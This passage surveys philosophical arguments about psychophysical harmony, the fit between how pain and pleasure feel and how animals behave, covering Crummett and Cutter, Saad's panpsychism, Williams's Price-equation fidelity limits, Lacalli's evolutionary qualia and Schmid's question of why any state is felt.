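The people in the two worlds make the same movements and have the same number of children, so selection would produce the same brains in both. But in the swapped world people flee from what feels good and cheerfully inflict agony on those they love, a life Crummett and Cutter call "a pathetic farce". Our world looks lucky by comparison because our feelings fit our behavior, and selection cannot explain that fit.

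Swapped colours would be less strange than swapped pleasure and pain. People to whom tomatoes looked green would call that look "red" and would be right by their own use of the word, whereas a person who said "this feeling is bad" during a delightful experience would be wrong. People could also be wrong about similarity. If the laws linking processing to experience gave everyone the same buzzing sensation whatever they saw, everyone would still say that red looks more like orange than like green, but this would be false.

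Crummett and Cutter compare two machines that print words and make sounds. One makes a crunching noise before printing "HIGH" and a soft buzz before printing "LOUD". A common cause inside the machine would explain this pattern. The other plays a high note before "HIGH", a loud noise before "LOUD" and a rising tone before "RISING". A common cause would explain why each word comes with its own sound, but not why the sounds match what the words mean. Likewise, a brain state that causes both a report and a feeling does not explain why the report is true of the feeling.

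### Whether the fit needs a special explanation

Functionalists can reply that pain is a certain functional state, F, which makes animals avoid things, and that nobody has to explain why a thing is identical to itself. Crummett and Cutter accept that this identity would explain the fit between how pain feels and what it does. But they object that functionalism in general implies only that pain is some functional state or other. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 candidates and only F would fit. Before looking at the evidence, a functionalist has no more reason to expect F than any other candidate, so the chance of a fit is 1 in 100. A dualist considering 100 possible laws, only one of which would fit, would get the same answer.

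This objection depends on whether reasoning alone could rule out the other 99 candidates. Some functionalists think it could, because they take avoidance to be part of what "pain" means. Crummett and Cutter set this view aside. Defenders of phenomenal concepts cannot give the same reply, because they accept that nobody can deduce feelings from functions, so the objection is harder for them to answer. They could point out that, before chemists investigated, water might have turned out to be any of thousands of substances, and nobody thinks it a suspicious coincidence that it is H₂O. Crummett and Cutter would answer that it is special for pain to be F, because a designer who valued harmony would have chosen that.

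Their own explanation is that God chose the laws. Suppose harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists as if atheism is true. Someone who starts out thinking God's existence is a tenth as probable as atheism should then think it 1/10 × 50 = 5 times as probable. Someone who starts at one ten-thousandth ends at only one two-hundredth. The argument can therefore persuade some people and not others, even if they agree about harmony.

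Another reply is that pain is bad only because of what it does, so a swap could not make people wrongly avoid a good feeling. Crummett and Cutter ask us to imagine a mind without a body that has exactly the experience of someone being tortured. It has no behaviour, yet its pain seems just as bad. The example will not convince functionalists, who doubt that a mind without the right causes and effects could have that experience.

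One could also object that feelings in our world do not always fit. Chronic pain that outlasts an injury is a plausible example, because it no longer protects the person. This pain no longer fits any harm, but it still fits people's behaviour, because they try to end it. The fit between feeling and behaviour is what changes in the swapped world.

Saad once proposed that a basic law makes each experience cause the response it gives most reason for. Pain would then cause avoidance because it gives most reason for avoidance. Saad now thinks that such laws would probably conflict with physics, and that it would be just as puzzling why they hold instead of laws that mismatch experiences and responses.

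Saad now suggests that harmony supports panpsychism, the view that conscious subjects are everywhere in nature. A lottery win is less surprising when thousands of people have bought tickets. Similarly, if rocks and stars have experiences that fit nothing they do, it is less surprising that some things have experiences that fit their behaviour. One objection is that other people's tickets do not make a particular person more likely to win. Saad replies that we know how lottery winners are chosen, but have no comparable knowledge of how we came to observe harmony. Even so, panpsychism attributes feelings to countless objects whose behaviour gives no sign of them, and it still seems lucky that animals are among the things whose feelings fit their behaviour.

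### When feelings follow structure only loosely

The swapped world has strict laws, so each brain state always comes with the same feeling. The link could also be loose, with similar brain states producing different feelings in different animals. Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, calculates how much selection on physical structure could change feelings if the link were loose. Williams assumes that qualities exist and that nobody can derive them from structure, and studies only how qualities and structure vary together.

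Let s be a structural trait, such as the strength of the state that makes an animal withdraw, and q a quality, such as how much the state hurts. Williams measures how well structure predicts quality by the fidelity

ŝ = √( Var(E[q|s]) / Var(q) ),

where E[q|s] is the average hurt among animals with the same structure, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Fidelity is 1 if the structure fixes the feeling exactly, and 0 if the average feeling is the same whatever the structure.

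George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δq̄ = Cov(w, q) + E[w Δq].

Here w is an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average. The covariance, Cov(w, q), is positive if animals with more of the trait leave more offspring, so it measures selection. The other term covers differences between parents and their offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

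Williams assumes that quality is related to fitness only through structure. The part of q that s does not predict then has no connection with w and drops out of the covariance. The spread of the remaining part is ŝ times the spread of q. Since no covariance can be larger than the product of the two spreads,

|Cov(w, q)| ≤ ŝ √( Var(w) Var(q) ).

In an invented example, two animals with a weak withdrawal state have w = 0.8, and two with a strong one have w = 1.2. Hurt averages 10 in each row of the table and has a variance of 25.

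| Hurt in the two weak-state animals | Hurt in the two strong-state animals | Fidelity | Change in average hurt from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 15, 15 | 1 | +1.0 |
| 3, 11 | 9, 17 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 5, 15 | 5, 15 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the weak-state animals average 7 and the strong-state animals average 13. The variance of these averages is 9, and √(9/25) = 0.6. Selection on the structure is equally strong in every row, but it affects the feeling less as the link between the two weakens.

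Changes between parents and offspring can overwhelm this effect. Suppose that in the middle row offspring hurt 3 units less than their parents on average. The other term in Price's equation is then −3, so the average falls by 2.4 even though selection favours more hurt. Williams's "qualitative selection limit" compares the size of that term, divided by √(Var(w) Var(q)), with the fidelity. When the first value is much larger, selection no longer shapes the quality effectively. Here the values are 3 and 0.6. In one of Williams's simulations, with a fidelity of 0.006, the structure improved steadily over the generations while the quality varied chaotically.

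Williams also states a tighter limit, in which the correlation between fitness and quality is at most ŝ times the correlation between fitness and structure, but this does not hold in general. Suppose equal numbers of animals are too cold, comfortable and too hot, with fitness w = 0.5, 2 and 0.5 and discomfort 1, 0 and 1. Fitness has no correlation with temperature, because both extremes are equally bad, but it has a perfect negative correlation with discomfort. Under the tighter limit, this second correlation would have to be zero. The limit does hold if fitness changes linearly with the structure.

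The broader limit bears on James's argument. *Structure & Quality* (Williams, 2025) describes five models, including one in which qualities depend on structure but have no effects. Even in that model, if the dependence is exact, selection on structure changes the feelings as much as it possibly could. But high fidelity does not guarantee a good fit, because fidelity measures only how reliably a feeling goes with a state. In the swapped world, for example, burns reliably feel delightful. If we reverse the first row of the table, so that the weak state hurts 15 and the strong state 5, the fidelity is still 1, but selection would make animals withdraw more strongly and hurt less.

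### An ancestral quale

Biologists can ask how qualia changed over time without explaining the link between brain states and feelings. In *Consciousness as a Product of Evolution*, Thurston Lacalli (2021) assumes that consciousness started simple, like other products of evolution. He uses the term "selector circuit" for a circuit that produces one particular experience and not another, and imagines a space in which every point is a possible version of such a circuit. Circuits that produce fear might form a region of this space, with panic at one end.

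Offspring have slightly different circuits from their parents. If a parent's circuit is near the edge of its region, its offspring's circuits may easily fall outside and produce a different experience or none. Over many generations, selection removes the circuits near the edges, so the regions shrink and move apart. On the region account, this is another reason to expect separate regions, besides the advantage of telling things apart.

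Lacalli also imagines an experience space, whose points are qualia, and asks whether today's qualia descend from an ancestral one, an "ur-quale". He describes two possibilities. In the "evaporating puddle", the first experience was a vague mixture, and separate qualia condensed out of it, each keeping something of the original. In the "branched tree", the first experience was narrow and definite, and its descendants diverged until most no longer resembled it. Touch and hearing both rely on cells that respond to mechanical force, so the experiences of a pinprick and a musical note might descend from one that combined features of both. The experiences of light and sound may have no common ancestor. When Lacalli wrote this, nobody could yet identify selector circuits in a brain, so these are proposals to be tested with future data.

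Lacalli (2022), in *On the origins and evolution of qualia*, argues that experience space must have many dimensions. In a space with only three, colour might have to share an axis with pitch, making yellow a higher-pitched experience than blue. Lacalli suggests that early experiences spread across many dimensions, and that evolution gradually confined each kind of experience to its own dimensions.

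In Lacalli's view, experience space is fixed and contains every quale that neural activity could produce. Evolution selects the useful ones, much as shell-building animals came to use calcium from among the minerals in seawater. Selection explains why shells contain calcium, but not why calcium exists or why its compounds are hard. Similarly, it might explain why animals came to have circuits that produce pain, but not why those circuits produce pain. Lacalli explicitly sets the hard problem aside, arguing that only the usefulness of consciousness matters for evolution.

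### Why any state is felt

Schmid's *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* describes a problem about the existence of feeling that arises whether or not feelings fit. Suppose experience depends on laws that link physical states to feelings. These laws might have applied only to states that never occur. If pain accompanied only state Z, for example, and nothing were ever in state Z, there would be no pain. Anyone who posits such laws has to explain why they apply to any states that do occur.

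Natural selection cannot explain why processing is felt, because it changes which states are common and not which laws link brain states to feelings. Given those laws, it can explain why feeling is widespread. If every state that a brain broadcasts widely is felt, and broadcasting helps animals survive, then selection will make animals that feel common. It would still not explain why broadcast states are felt. The region account needs no such law, because it identifies feelings with the regions, so that the evolution of the regions is the evolution of feelings. But then the identity explains why processing is felt, and selection does not, since the evolutionary story is the same whether or not the identity is true.

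One might argue instead that evolution had to give feelings to animals that plan. Such an animal has to weigh food against danger, and reasoning alone gives it no reason to care about either. Knowing that food prevents death helps only if the animal cares about dying. Some things have to count as good or bad without a further reason, and hunger and pain seem to. In a rare condition called pain asymbolia, which can follow damage to brain areas involved in emotion and motivation, people recognise pain but it does not distress them, and they may do little to avoid injury.

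The argument gives good reason to think that planning animals need signals that influence their decisions, more strongly when the need is urgent. But this describes only what the signals do. A functionalist can say that a signal that does all of this is a feeling. Others can ask why it could not have the same effects without being felt. Pain asymbolia does not settle the question, because the brain damage removes the signal's influence along with its unpleasantness.
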